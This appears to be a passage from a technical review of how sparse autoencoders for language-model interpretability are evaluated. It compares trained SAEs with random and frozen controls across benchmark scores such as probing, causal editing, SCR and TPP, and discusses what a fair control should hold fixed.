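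The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from February 2026, concluded that SAEs in their current state "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". Korznikov and colleagues later narrowed this conclusion to the evaluation metrics, which they now call insufficient to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They describe the results as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

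If a trained SAE and a control get the same score, the score isn't evidence that the trained SAE is better, but the two may still differ in ways the score doesn't measure. In the earlier example, a latent that missed three-quarters of the French text had almost the same detection score as one that caught all of it.

Causal editing is a clear example of a metric with too little range. The score averages how well an edit changes the intended attribute and how well it leaves the others alone. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, because it fails completely on the first measure and succeeds completely on the second. In layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54, including the fully trained ones. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.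 When scores are all this close to that of an edit that does nothing, a tie between two SAEs is almost no evidence about either dictionary.

Near-equal probing scores have a different explanation. With so many random latents to choose from, the best one can do much better than chance. Suppose two classes of text differ by 10 standard deviations along one direction, with equal noise in every direction. A latent along that direction would separate them almost perfectly. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the best match has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with that direction. The classes differ by about 0.9 standard deviations along this best match, which is enough to classify about 67% of texts correctly.

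### An audit of the benchmark scores

The closest thing to a reply is *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026), which tested six of the scores in SAEBench. Chanin reran each score five times on the same SAE, tracked the scores as SAEs trained on 1.5 billion tokens, and compared them with how well 35 SAEs recovered the known features in SynthSAEBench.

To compute the spurious correlation removal (SCR) score, researchers train a classifier on biased data, in which, for example, all the doctors are men. They then remove the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. For the targeted probe perturbation (TPP) score, they train separate classifiers for several professions, remove the latents that matter most to one classifier, and measure how much more its accuracy falls than the others'.

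In the table, the smallest reliable difference is the smallest gap between two SAEs, with one run each, that is unlikely to be noise. The correlations are rank correlations with MCC, and both real versions of probing have the same synthetic counterpart.

| Score | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true recovery | As training proceeds |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.004 | 0.48 to 0.70 | improves |
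| Probing on 5 datasets, one latent | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 | improves |
| Labelling | 0.016 | not testable | improves |
| Causal editing | 0.004 | not testable | improves |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.031 | 0.65 | worsens for 2 of 4 SAEs |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.086 | −0.64 | worsens |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.039 | −0.03 | improves |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.039 | 0.60 | worsens |

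The average TPP score with 10 latents removed was 0.025, less than the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs. A perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored lower on SCR with 10 latents removed than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends against using either metric. Ghosh and colleagues have similar results for SCR. In one of their configurations, the SCR score fell from 0.229 with 5 million training tokens to −0.084 with 50 million, while the labelling score rose from 0.692 to 0.736.

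Probing on 113 datasets, known as sae-probes, held up best. Chanin credits the larger number of datasets and more careful fitting of the classifiers. The test still didn't reliably distinguish similar SAEs. When he compared four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, only 7 of 34 scores had a signal clearly larger than the differences between seeds, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction is the steadiest thing to measure, which may help explain why people rely on it so much, but that doesn't make it the right thing to measure.

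Chanin also tested two deliberately broken versions of a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One had its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. The other was random throughout, with a threshold that gave it the same L0 as the original.

| SAE | sae-probes | Labelling | Causal editing | SCR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 |
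| Fully random | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder did not change the probing or labelling scores, because both depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder, as Korznikov and colleagues did, was therefore no real handicap on these scores, since the encoder could still learn. The proper control is the frozen encoder for probing and labelling, and the fully frozen decoder for editing. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained BatchTopK SAE clearly beat both controls, scoring 0.721 against the frozen encoder's 0.638 on probing and 0.720 against the fully frozen decoder's 0.554 on editing.

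The trained SAE's advantage is real but much smaller than its raw scores suggest. A fully random SAE has a labelling score of 0.694, which on its own could be mistaken for the score of a decent SAE. The best score in the audit can support the claim that a few latents identify a concept, but not any claim about decoder directions, which researchers use for steering.

### What a fair control holds fixed

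A control should differ from the trained SAE only in the part whose learning is in question. Several other things affect the scores and need to stay the same:

- The number of dimensions, latents and active latents. In a study of compact SAEs, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, the main controls fix these three and not the number of learned parameters. Matching parameters would have meant a smaller dictionary, and so an easier or harder recovery problem.
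- How activity is spread over inputs and latents. Two SAEs can have the same L0 when one uses a similar number of latents on every input and the other uses very few on most inputs and hundreds on some.
- The training data, the number of tokens and the effort spent on tuning.
- The way researchers pick latents for scoring. The best of 73,728 latents will look better than the best of 4,096.

A random control can match a trained SAE's average number of active latents but still differ in how that number is distributed. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares a trained SAE with a random encoder that has the same 131,072 latents. They averaged 122.6 and 127.8 active latents, but the random encoder had a median of only 50, and 11% of its latents never fired on the sample used to set its threshold. The trained SAE performed clearly better, although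 some of its lead could come from this difference in distribution. The researchers did set a good example by deciding in advance which results would make them withdraw their main claim.

Random controls also do better on some scores than on others. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) applies SAEs to a transformer trained on disease histories. Random features left 67% of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.2% for the SAE, but they did better than the SAE on some measures of how selectively a feature relates to particular medical contexts. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAEs to check predictions about clinical trials, random directions did worse than SAE latents on tests of their names. Korznikov and colleagues sensibly advise reading the gap between SAEs and random controls separately on each metric, since a single pass or fail would hide these differences.

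Beating a random control is also a weak test, since even PCA would easily pass it when reconstructing photographs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), latents from a random GPT-2 got high label scores even though other seeds did not reproduce the latents, so comparing seeds can catch problems that label scores miss.

Researchers also need a positive control, a case where they know the score should be high. Without one, they can't tell whether a low score means that the SAE is bad or that no SAE could score well. Chanin's perfect SAE is a positive control on synthetic data, and it exposed the problem with SCR. For a similar check on real activations, researchers could add a small, known direction to a language model's activations on chosen tokens, train an SAE on the result, and see whether a single latent recovers it. They could vary how strong and how common the added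 feature is, and whether it tends to occur with others. This would show which features an SAE could recover from real activations if they were there, though not whether the model's own features are of the same kind.
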